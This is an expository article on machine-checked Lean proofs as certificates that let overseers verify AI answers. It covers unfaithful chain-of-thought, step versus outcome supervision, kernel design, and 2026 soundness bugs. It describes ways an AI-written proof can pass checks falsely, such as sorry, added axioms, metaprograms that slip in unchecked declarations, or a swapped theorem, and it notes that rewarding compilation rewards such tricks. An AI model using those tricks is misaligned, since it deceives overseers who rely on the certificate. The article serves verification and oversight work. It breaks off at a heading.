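# Machine-checked proofs as certificates for AI answers: what they assure and how far they extend

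## What it means for an answer to be certified by its steps

A machine-checked proof is an argument written in enough detail for a computer to confirm each step. People write theorems and proofs in a formal language using a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which checks them mechanically. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof in Lean is code, that the computer tests each step against the rules of logic, and that the checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. Proof assistants are decades older than today's language models, but AI systems now write proofs for them in bulk. To compare machine-written proofs with human ones, Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics alone.

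Formal proofs are of interest beyond mathematics because they are the strictest known way to back an answer with reasons, and AI systems give many answers with reasons. The person or institution that decides whether to rely on such an answer is the overseer, for example an engineer about to merge a model's code or a regulator reading a model's analysis. An answer need not depend on the reasons given for it, and unless it does, the overseer can't rely on the natural approach of reading the reasons and accepting the answer if they look sound.

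*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model whose stated reasoning doesn't lead to its answer. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some at $15 each to pay for video games. He buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The model calculates that 13 sets would bring in $195 and that the games cost $160, adds the leftover $5 to $195 to get $200, and then gives the answer as 0, which doesn't follow from any of these steps. (The right answer is 2, because John needed $165 and so sold eleven sets.) The model's reasoning lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that actually produced the answer. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the reasoning looks to a human reader. Reasoning that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because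 it leads people to trust it without good reason.

Training a model to get answers right does not reliably make its answers depend on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at every possible point, forced an immediate answer each time, and measured how far the probability of the model's final answer differed from its value after the full reasoning. An average difference of zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. On 19 tasks the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell, and on 18 it ended close to zero. It rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points, which suggests that the model used its reasoning when it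 could not get the answer without it. A model of this size is a poor guide to how often the largest current systems answer independently of their reasoning, but the result shows that the dependence cannot be assumed.

### Judging the answer and judging the steps

Outcome-based supervision rewards correct final answers and ignores how the model reached them, while process-based supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One model trained on final answers was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its steps stated that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in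 a day.

A check of the final answer would accept that solution. Training on final answers alone left 23.5% of answers wrong, slightly more than the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Human raters looked only at solutions with correct answers and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the raters disagreed a good deal. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, depending on whether one rater's objection was enough. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest judging outcomes when a task has a reliable and complete test of the result, and judging the process otherwise.

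Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took process supervision much further at OpenAI. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems, as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores the first network's solutions. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions gave the right answer to 78.2% of held-out problems. On questions from recent exams, the reward model trained on steps reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for one trained on outcomes.

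How often correct answers rest on bad reasoning depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. When models had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique in support, which is less surprising because a random choice would be right half the time. But *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that a small model trained on outcomes did far better on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, when graders counted only its answers than when they also required sound reasoning. That measure, however, counts a problem as solved if any one of up to 64 attempts succeeds, and AIME answers are all whole numbers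 below 1,000, so the model has many chances to be right by luck.

Supervising steps improves the solutions, but the overseer ends up with a score from another neural network. If she distrusts the model that wrote the answer, she has no obvious reason to trust the model that graded it.

### One question, checked four ways

A word problem from Lyu and colleagues shows how the checking can become stricter. Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long. How many minutes does Royce take?

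A language model, reasoning in free-form prose, wrote that Royce takes "2 * 2 + 40 = 80 + 40 = 120 minutes". It doubled a number of hours and added minutes without converting the units, and it also got the arithmetic wrong. These steps don't certify the answer, and they help only a reader who is willing to redo them.

Lyu and colleagues instead had the model write a short Python program, with comments in English, and left the calculation to the Python interpreter. The program sets Rob's time to 2 * 60, sets Royce's to twice that plus 40, and returns 280, which is correct. The overseer has a guarantee that the answer came from running those lines. This early design used a model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023, and it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 72.3%. Most of the benefit came from the interpreter. When the researchers removed it and had the model predict the program's result,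 accuracy fell by 50.8 points. *Logic-LM* (2023) did much the same with logic solvers, and described the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

That condition matters a great deal, because if the model had written "minus 40", the interpreter would have returned 200 just as faithfully. On questions that require general knowledge, human annotators judged only about two-thirds of the programs behind correct answers to be fully correct. One of these programs correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great after listing Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan. The program fully explains the answer, but, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, nothing explains why the model wrote that program.

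A stricter method checks the steps themselves. In Liu, Yuan and colleagues' *Safe* (2025), a language model translates each step of a prose solution into a small Lean theorem, and an automated prover tries to prove it. For Royce, the theorems would be 2 × 60 = 120 and 2 × 120 + 40 = 280. The claim that 2 × 2 + 40 = 120 would get no proof, because it is false. But a correct step may also go unproved, because the translation garbled it or the prover ran out of attempts, and some steps, especially in geometry and combinatorics, are hard to translate into Lean at all. Safe therefore records one of four outcomes for each step: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of outcomes into a score. *HERMES* (2025) also checks the translation, by turning each Lean statement back into English and asking a language model whether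 the meaning is the same.

A solution can fail to answer the question even when every step is proved. For example, a solution that doesn't convert hours into minutes would contain the step 2 × 2 + 40 = 44, which is true but doesn't represent the problem correctly.

A formal proof covers the connections as well. In Lean the whole problem might read:

```
theorem shingling (rob royce : Nat)
    (h1 : rob = 2 * 60)
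    (h2 : royce = 2 * rob + 40) :
    royce = 280 := by omega
```

The lines labelled h1 and h2 are the assumptions, royce = 280 is the conclusion, and omega is a command that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has to trust omega, because Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs, checks the finished proof in full. The overseer therefore doesn't have to take any step between the assumptions and the conclusion on faith. An error about hours and minutes could now be only in the statement, where she can see it.

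The proof is also a certificate, an object delivered with an answer that lets someone who distrusts the producer check the answer mechanically. *ProofSketcher* (2026) traces the principle back to proof-carrying code, a scheme for safely using software from an untrusted supplier when the supplier provides a proof with it. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it, and however many failed attempts came first. A formal proof is the limiting case among answers backed by steps because a checker independent of the producer checks every step. Checking the same steps again can only guard against a faulty checker.

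The extra rigour adds very little for a sum this small. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting. A proof has an advantage over running a program when a claim covers more cases than anyone could run. One such claim is that Royce takes at least 40 minutes longer than Rob, however long Rob takes. No number of program runs can establish this for every possible time, but a one-line proof can, because if Rob takes r minutes, Royce takes 2r + 40, which is never less than r + 40.

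The Python program produced the answer, whereas a model may arrive at 280 first and construct a formal proof afterwards, so the proof need not show how the model reasoned. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether 280 is right, because the proof supports the answer however the model reached it. She still needs the model's stated reasoning to be faithful if she wants to know what else the model might do.

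### Three links between a proof and a decision

The proof assistant's kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, the basic principles that the proof assistant accepts without proof. To act on a certified answer, the overseer also needs the formal statement to match what she asked and its assumptions to hold in the world.

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) distinguishes whether a claimed proof is a real derivation in its formal system from whether it proves the theorem its author claims. Independent checking settles the first question, but it still requires some trust. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists what we must trust: the axioms, the checking program, the hardware that runs it, and the honesty of whoever reports the verdict. These demands are modest, since people already trust computer hardware with their lives in hospitals and aircraft,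 and anyone can inspect a public checking program.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the original question. If the model had misread the problem and written h2 as royce = 2 * (rob + 40), Lean would have accepted a valid proof that Royce takes 320 minutes. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, though he also thinks the division of labour is a good one, since the machine checks the long part and the human reads the short part. For the ten research results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured 379 bytes of proof for every byte of statement. They also argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that no program can replace the human reader. A program could only compare the statement with another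 formal version of the question, and a person would then have to judge whether that version was right.

Whether the shingling theorem's assumptions hold depends on facts about roofing. Very few people could shingle a house in two hours, and if Rob can't, the theorem is still true but Royce will be nowhere near finished after 280 minutes. A theorem about prime numbers hardly raises this difficulty because it assumes nothing about the physical world, but a proof about a bridge, a program running on a real chip or a patient's dose assumes a great deal. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) separates showing that an output meets a stated specification from showing that it is correct about external reality. It attempts only the first, on the ground that the second would require a formalization of the world. A certificate can, however, list its assumptions by name, so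 that someone who knows better can reject them. In the shingling theorem the doubtful assumption is h1, which a roofer could dispute without reading the proof.

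## How a proof assistant checks a proof

The proof of the shingling theorem was a single word, omega. Commands like this, called tactics, leave out almost everything, including which facts about arithmetic the proof uses and how they fit together. The kernel can't check such a proof directly, so Lean first fills in the detail, in stages described in its reference manual. A parser turns the characters of the file into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic notation. Elaboration then translates the result into a much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes. This produces a proof term, a formal object with every step explicit. The kernel checks the proof term and accepts or rejects the theorem.

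A tactic can search for a proof in any way, but it can only produce a term for the kernel to check. This is why Lean's developers can claim that bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". The Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division of work in Rocq, where tactics build a proof term and the kernel verifies it.

The kernel can be small because the core language is small. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, lists only ten kinds of expression, including functions, applications of a function to an argument, and references by name to earlier definitions and theorems.

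### Propositions as types

Many programming languages give every expression a type and use the types to catch mistakes. The number 7 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that measures the length of a piece of text has the type String → Nat. If a programmer applies that function to 7, the compiler reports an error because 7 isn't text.

Lean catches mistakes in proofs with the same kind of check. It treats each proposition as a type whose elements are the proofs of that proposition. Just as 7 : Nat means that 7 is a natural number, h : A means that h is a proof of A. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B, which is why Lean uses the same arrow for implications and functions. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. The proposition False is a type with no elements. This way of treating propositions as types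 is called the Curry–Howard correspondence. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that it reduces checking a proof to checking that a term has the right type.

Take the theorem that "A and B" implies "B and A". An author might write it with tactics:

```
theorem and_flip (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The tactic intro assumes that A ∧ B is true and names the assumption h. The goal is now B ∧ A, which constructor splits into two goals, B and A. Each exact then supplies the half of h that its goal needs. From these commands Lean builds the following proof term:

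```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) =>
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The term is a short program that takes a pair apart and puts it back together the other way round. The functions And.left and And.right return the two halves of a pair, and And.intro makes a new pair. (The full term also records which propositions And.intro is joining, here B and then A.) The kernel now does the following:

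1. It checks that no earlier declaration has the name and_flip and that the statement is a well-formed proposition with no stray variables.
2. It sees that the term is a function. It supposes that A and B are propositions and that h is a proof of A ∧ B, and turns to the body of the function.
3. It looks up the type of And.intro. To produce a proof of B ∧ A, And.intro needs a proof of B followed by a proof of A.
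4. It works out the type of And.right h. Since h is a proof of A ∧ B, And.right h is a proof of B, as required.
5. It finds in the same way that And.left h is a proof of A.
6. It concludes that the body is a proof of B ∧ A, and so the whole term has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A, for any propositions A and B.
7. It compares this type with the theorem's statement. They agree, so it adds and_flip to the environment, the stock of declarations that later proofs can use.

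If a faulty tactic had left the halves in their original order, And.intro would receive And.left h, a proof of A, where it needs a proof of B. The kernel would then stop at step 4 and report an error. It needs no special rules for conjunction to do this, because it only compares types.

Longer proofs usually use intermediate claims, which an author introduces with the word `have`. Lean turns each one into a function application, passing the claim's proof to a function that derives the rest of the argument from it. The kernel checks every such claim, even those the proof doesn't need. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's AI-written proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The kernel still accepts these proofs, because clumsiness doesn't make a proof invalid.

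### Induction and equality by computation

The flipping of A and B uses only logic. To prove anything about numbers, Lean first has to define them, and it does so with an inductive type, a type given by a complete list of the ways to build its elements:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

Lean declares the natural numbers as a type in which every member is either zero or the successor of another member, so 2 is succ (succ zero). From this declaration Lean derives a rule called a recursor, Nat.rec. To define something for every number with Nat.rec, an author gives its value at zero and a way to get from its value at n to its value at n + 1. When the thing being defined is a proof, this is ordinary mathematical induction. Lean's textbook therefore treats induction as a special case of recursion, and the kernel needs no separate rule for it.

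Addition works by recursion on its second argument, according to two equations:

```
m + zero   = m
m + succ n = succ (m + n)
```

The kernel can calculate with these equations. To work out 2 + 1, it reads 1 as succ zero, applies the second equation to get succ (2 + zero), and applies the first to get succ 2, which is 3. A proof that 2 + 1 = 3 therefore needs only the term rfl, short for reflexivity, which proves that anything equals itself. The kernel computes until both sides are the same and then accepts the proof. The term rfl also proves n + 0 = n for an unknown n, because the first equation applies whatever n is.

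It does not prove 0 + n = n. The equations for addition look at the second argument, and when that is an unknown n, the kernel can't tell whether to use the equation for zero or the one for successors. The calculation gets stuck, although the claim is obviously true. The author has to use induction:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
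```

Here ih is the induction hypothesis, a proof that 0 + n = n for the particular n reached so far. The function congrArg applies the same operation to both sides of an equation, so congrArg Nat.succ ih proves that succ (0 + n) = succ n. *Notes on Lean* proves the fact in the same way. Slightly tidied, the proof term is:

```
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun x => 0 + x = x)
  rfl
  (fun n ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
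  n
```

The line with the word motive states the property that the induction will prove. The kernel looks up the type of Nat.rec, which requires a proof of this property for zero, 0 + 0 = 0. The term uses rfl for this proof, and both sides evaluate to 0 by the first equation. Nat.rec also requires a function that turns a proof of 0 + n = n into a proof of 0 + succ n = succ n. The function in the term instead returns a proof of succ (0 + n) = succ n. The second equation for addition turns 0 + succ n into succ (0 + n), so the kernel treats the two statements as the same and accepts the proof. This proves the theorem for every natural number, although the kernel has checked only the zero and successor cases.

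Writing large numbers with the successor function `succ` would be impractical, since one million would take a million nested applications of it. Lean's kernel therefore stores numbers in the usual compact form and does basic arithmetic on them directly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who relies on this shortcut is probably also trusting a library for handling very large whole numbers.

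### What the kernel takes as given

When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has checked that the theorem follows from the typing rules, the axioms and the definitions in the environment. The typing rules are the ones used in the two proofs above. For instance, applying a function of type A → B to something of type A gives something of type B. If the rules allowed someone to prove a contradiction, acceptance by even a perfect kernel would be no evidence that a theorem is true.

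The kernel checks only that an axiom is well formed, which means that a false axiom gets through. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example:

```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel accepts this proof that 2 equals 5, because anything follows from a contradiction. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

- Propositional extensionality, or propext, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. An author can then replace "P or False" with "P" wherever it occurs.
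- Quot.sound concerns quotients, which treat related things as one. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour. The axiom makes them equal once the author has declared them to be related.
- Classical.choice produces an element of any type that has at least one, without saying which. With its help Lean derives the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false.

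Lean's developers describe these three as known to be consistent. This consistency is relative, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. An overseer who accepts ordinary mathematics has no special reason to worry about them, since mathematicians routinely use equivalent principles.

Definitions need more attention, because a theorem about prime numbers is about whatever the author has defined as prime. An example on Lean's website defines a number as prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and itself divides it. If the author had left out "greater than 1", 0 and 1 would have counted as prime, and the kernel would still have accepted the definition and every theorem that followed from it. The kernel does reject definitions that would break the logic. For instance, if a definition could refer freely to itself, someone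 could define a proof of False as that same proof. The definition of addition also refers to itself, but this is safe because each step moves to a smaller number. Lean compiles such definitions to recursors before passing them to the kernel.

Most authors take definitions from Mathlib, a library maintained by the Lean community, rather than writing them all themselves. Its more than one million lines cover subjects such as algebra, analysis, topology and probability, and include proved theorems that any later proof can cite by name. The Simons Foundation reports on a 2025 workshop where participants worked on the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become less frequent as they get larger. The theorem is old, but anyone can now use the definitions and smaller results they formalized along the way. In a project called Tau Ceti, AI systems now write and review a further library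 on top of Mathlib, while people choose what it should cover.

An overseer has more reason to trust a shared definition than one that a model wrote for a single answer. Many people have used Mathlib's definition of a prime number and would probably have noticed if it were wrong.

### Unfinished proofs and axiom audits

An author who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will continue as if the step were proved. This is useful in large projects. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician can set the architecture of a project while people around the world "fill the holes". But a finished proof must not contain `sorry`, because `sorry` stands for an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement.

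Lean shows a warning on a theorem that uses sorry directly. It is easier to miss when the gap is in something that the theorem depends on:

```
theorem shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 5 = 2 + 2 := shortcut.symm

#print axioms result
```

The second theorem merely turns the first one round, and its own proof is complete. The editor marks it with the same blue double check marks that appear beside any proved theorem. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, these marks appear even when a dependency is unfinished. The last line requests an axiom audit, a listing of every unproved assumption on which the theorem depends, however indirectly. It prints:

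```
'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms, and it may contain fewer. Colboubrani (2025) collected examples on Lean's discussion forum, from 1 + 1 = 2, which needs no axioms, to theorems that need all three. Any other name is a reason to look further. It may be an axiom that the author added, in which case the theorem can be trusted only as far as that axiom.

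An axiom may also come from a calculation that the kernel didn't do. Some proofs depend on computations that would take the kernel too long, so an author can have Lean compile them into fast machine code, run the code, and accept the result as an axiom. The overseer must then also trust the compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. Up to version 4.28, Lean recorded all such cases under a single axiom, Lean.trustCompiler. Since version 4.29, its main tactics for this purpose have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so an audit shows which results the kernel did not check.

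An audit does not list the assumptions written into the theorem's statement. The shingling theorem's statement assumes that Rob takes two hours, so that assumption would not appear in the audit even if it were absurd. An overseer therefore has to read the statement as well as the audit, and has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the copy of Lean that printed the audit.

### Two designs for a small checker

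Lean keeps the proof term after accepting it, so others can recheck it with a different program. A proof assistant that produces such terms in a small core language satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. In 1967 he began Automath, one of the first programs for checking mathematical proofs, which already treated propositions as types.

To have a Lean proof rechecked, a user runs an exporter, a program that writes the theorem and everything it depends on to a file in the core language. An independent checker, possibly written in another programming language, reads the file and applies the typing rules again. Nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker would reject a garbled proof, and a reader could notice a garbled statement when the checker displayed what it had checked. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one such checker, the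 first complete alternative to Lean's official kernel.

The other main design comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. An early version stored every proof in full and soon filled the memory of the computers of the time. Milner's solution was to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. In the new version, a theorem was a protected kind of object that only a few functions could create, each of which carried out one rule of logic. He and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, whose type system stopped all other code from creating a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle still follow this design. In HOL Light, the proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" can look like this:

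```
let h = ASSUME `A /\ B` in
DISCH `A /\ B` (CONJ (CONJUNCT2 h) (CONJUNCT1 h));;
```

The steps are almost the same as in Lean's proof term. ASSUME starts from A and B, CONJUNCT2 and CONJUNCT1 take out the two halves, CONJ joins them in the new order, and DISCH turns the assumption into a condition of the theorem. But Lean's kernel checks the term after it is complete, whereas HOL Light carries out each step as it reaches it. When the last function returns, HOL Light has the theorem but no record of the steps that produced it. Every step relies on a core of ten basic rules and three axioms. Functions such as CONJ combine those rules, so a mistake in such a function could not produce a false theorem.

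With the LCF design, an outsider normally checks a result by running the author's proof script in her own copy of the system, relying on the programming language to protect the theorems. With the de Bruijn design, she can give the finished proof term to any checker without running the author's code. This suits a certificate from a producer she distrusts, but it gives her the extra protection only if someone exports the proof and checks it elsewhere. A fully explicit term can also take up a lot of storage. In practice the designs overlap, because Isabelle can also record proof terms when a user asks for them.

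### Why checking is cheaper than finding

A proof term records every choice that its author had to make. When the kernel reaches And.right h, it applies the one typing rule for that kind of expression, without trying And.left h or searching Mathlib for a helpful theorem. Someone looking for a proof has to make those choices themselves. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has ten plausible moves, a blind search could face 10^20 sequences of moves, whereas a checker follows 20 steps. Good mathematicians and good AI systems try far fewer sequences, but many of their attempts still fail. They also have no general method that always works, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

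When a proof cites an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement and doesn't check its proof again. A new result may rest on thousands of Mathlib theorems, but once the kernel has checked the library, it only has to check the new part. Lean can also check many proofs at once, because the correctness of one doesn't depend on the details of another.

Rechecking Mathlib gives the most direct evidence that checking proofs is manageable. People took years to write the library, but Carneiro reports that a second program, Lean4Lean, can verify all of it from scratch and runs between 20% and 50% slower than the official kernel. An overseer can therefore leave nearly all the work to the producer of an answer.

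A short proof can be slow to check. The term `rfl` is three letters long, but if it is used to prove that two complicated programs give the same result, the kernel may have to do an enormous calculation to confirm it. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, kernels limit this work by unfolding definitions only as far as needed and by remembering comparisons that have already failed. A kernel that expanded everything would be unacceptably slow. The guide also warns that large projects such as Mathlib inevitably come to contain proofs that rely on the official kernel's speed at particular kinds of calculation, and that a new checker may have trouble with those proofs even if its logic is correct.

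## How a false proof can pass the checker, and the safeguards

The shortcuts that make a kernel fast give its programmers more places to make mistakes. In 2026, researchers working with AI models found several such mistakes in Lean, each of which allowed a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. A false theorem can also pass the checker even if the kernel has no mistakes. A file may compile even though the kernel never checked a proof of the theorem the overseer wanted, or the software that runs the kernel may malfunction.

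### Files that compile without proving their theorem

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service that has handled over 500 million requests to process Lean code. The paper lists common failures in AI-generated proofs that a successful compile can hide. The proof may contain `sorry`, depend on an axiom that its author added, or prove a different theorem under the name of the one requested. In the last case, an overseer who asked about all even numbers might receive a proof about only those below 100.

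A Lean file can also change how Lean behaves by defining notation, tactics and metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians rely on these features, but a metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel and can add a declaration to the environment without the kernel checking it. Later proofs can then cite that declaration as if the kernel had accepted it. An axiom audit in the same file may not reveal this, because the audit reads the environment that the metaprogram has altered.

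Lean's developers know about this weakness and accept it. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a discussion begun by Hanson (2026), Henrik Böving, speaking for the design of Lean's strictest checking tool, explained that everyday Lean "assumes its user is kind and well intended" and is faster as a result. That assumption is sensible for a mathematician checking her own work but poor for an AI system, because training that rewards a model whenever its proof compiles also rewards any trick that makes a file compile.

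### Flaws in the kernel

Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July 2026 for a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not guard against stray variables in one kind of definition. A metaprogram could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if it ran inside the kernel's process, where there were already cruder ways to get a false proof accepted.

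A more serious flaw came to light three days later, through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is still unsettled, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof in Lean on 25 July, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. According to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report.

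The flaw was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. A nested type contains itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. If none of the original type's parts used one of its parameters, the conversion dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it. The repaired kernel does. Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the flaw, because the part of Lean that prepares declarations for the kernel also checks these parameters. Only a metaprogram that sent its declaration directly to the kernel could avoid that check.

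In August Lean's developers fixed two more kernel flaws, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported with the help of the company's internal models. One came from a shortcut in how the kernel stored the results of comparisons. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it also recorded that a equals c. That equality was true, but the kernel's own test misses some true equalities and might have rejected this one if run on a and c alone. The result therefore depended on earlier comparisons. According to Lean's release notes, a crafted input used this to create a recursor, the rule behind induction, whose type didn't match the way it computed. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has compared directly.

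The other flaw was in the guard that stops functions from extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this guard because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, one proof that some number exists might use 0 and another might use 1. If a function could extract the number, it would have to return the same number for both proofs, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel applies the guard whenever a type is a proposition. But when it couldn't determine whether a type was a proposition, it treated the type as not being one and skipped the guard. It now rejects the proof instead.

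Lean's developers point out that the flaws Selsam found all require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but hardly at all for people compiling their own code. However, an overseer who accepts proofs from an AI system can't assume that the input is honest, and AI systems have now found such flaws.

### Flaws in the software around the kernel

A kernel can apply every rule correctly and still accept a false proof because of a flaw in the software it runs on. Selsam also reported a flaw of this kind. Lean counts how many places are using each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and overflowed when the count reached about 2.1 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make Lean free an object that was still in use and turn the resulting corruption into a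 proof of False. Lean now freezes the counter when it overflows.

The official kernel also depends on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. According to Lean's August release notes, GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can lead to false results in rare cases. Some of Lean's official Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2, and Lean can no longer be built with anything older than 6.3.0.

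The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw further from the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text: the logical definition, which the kernel uses, and fast compiled code. Given an extremely distant starting position, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem, with the editor showing its usual blue check marks.

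An axiom audit exposes this proof because it lists the extra axiom that Lean records when a result comes from compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the function's memory error about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted producer

An axiom audit catches `sorry`, added axioms and calculations done outside the kernel. To catch declarations that the kernel never checked, an overseer can replay the proof by loading the compiled file and sending its declarations through the kernel. The tool lean4checker does this, and Lean has included it as leanchecker since version 4.28. But a replay tool doesn't check that the theorem is the one the overseer asked for, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

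Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, deals with this by having the overseer keep her own copy of the statement. It works as follows:

1. The overseer writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The producer supplies a solution file.
2. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, which restricts the files that the solution's code can read or change and blocks access to the network.
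3. An exporter writes the compiled result out as text.
4. Comparator reads the text, rebuilds every expression from it, and checks that the theorem is the one in the challenge file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. The kernel checks the rebuilt declarations. The overseer can have a second kernel check them as well.

Hanson showed in January 2026 why the third step matters. He produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem whose audit listed a single standard axiom. The proof relied on a malformed number in memory that no ordinary Lean code could build. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers about the number's size. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, which compares a proof with a separate statement but reads the compiled file directly. It failed Comparator because the exporter wrote the malformed number as an ordinary one, so the proof no longer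 worked.

SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix in less than six hours. The tool had checked for unsafe definitions only after replaying the proof, when the replay had already dropped them. It now checks before the replay. Böving argued that other malformed objects would almost certainly work too, and that the only consistent defence is never to load a compiled file from someone you distrust.

Comparator can't compensate for a flaw in the kernel. According to Lean's announcement of the July fix, the flaw behind the Collatz disproof could be exploited even through Comparator. The false proof consisted of declarations that the exporter could write out faithfully, and the official kernel then accepted them.

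Strict checking also takes longer. Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 real requests through Comparator, SafeVerify and their own tool, verify_proof, which compares the statement and the axioms but doesn't replay the proof. The median check took 96 seconds with Comparator, 10 seconds with SafeVerify and about one second with verify_proof. Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests and agreed with verify_proof on the other 938. SafeVerify disagreed with verify_proof seven times, but only because of how Lean names private helper theorems, so none of the seven involved a false proof.

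This agreement offers limited reassurance because 880 of the 938 were rejections. The faster tool accepted only 58 proofs. Comparator confirmed all of them, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrongly accepted proofs could still be as high as about 5%. Xin and colleagues also say that someone can construct a false proof that passes verify_proof. The fast check is reasonable for sorting through thousands of attempts, but an overseer who means to act on a result can wait a minute and a half for Comparator.

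### Whether independent kernels fail independently

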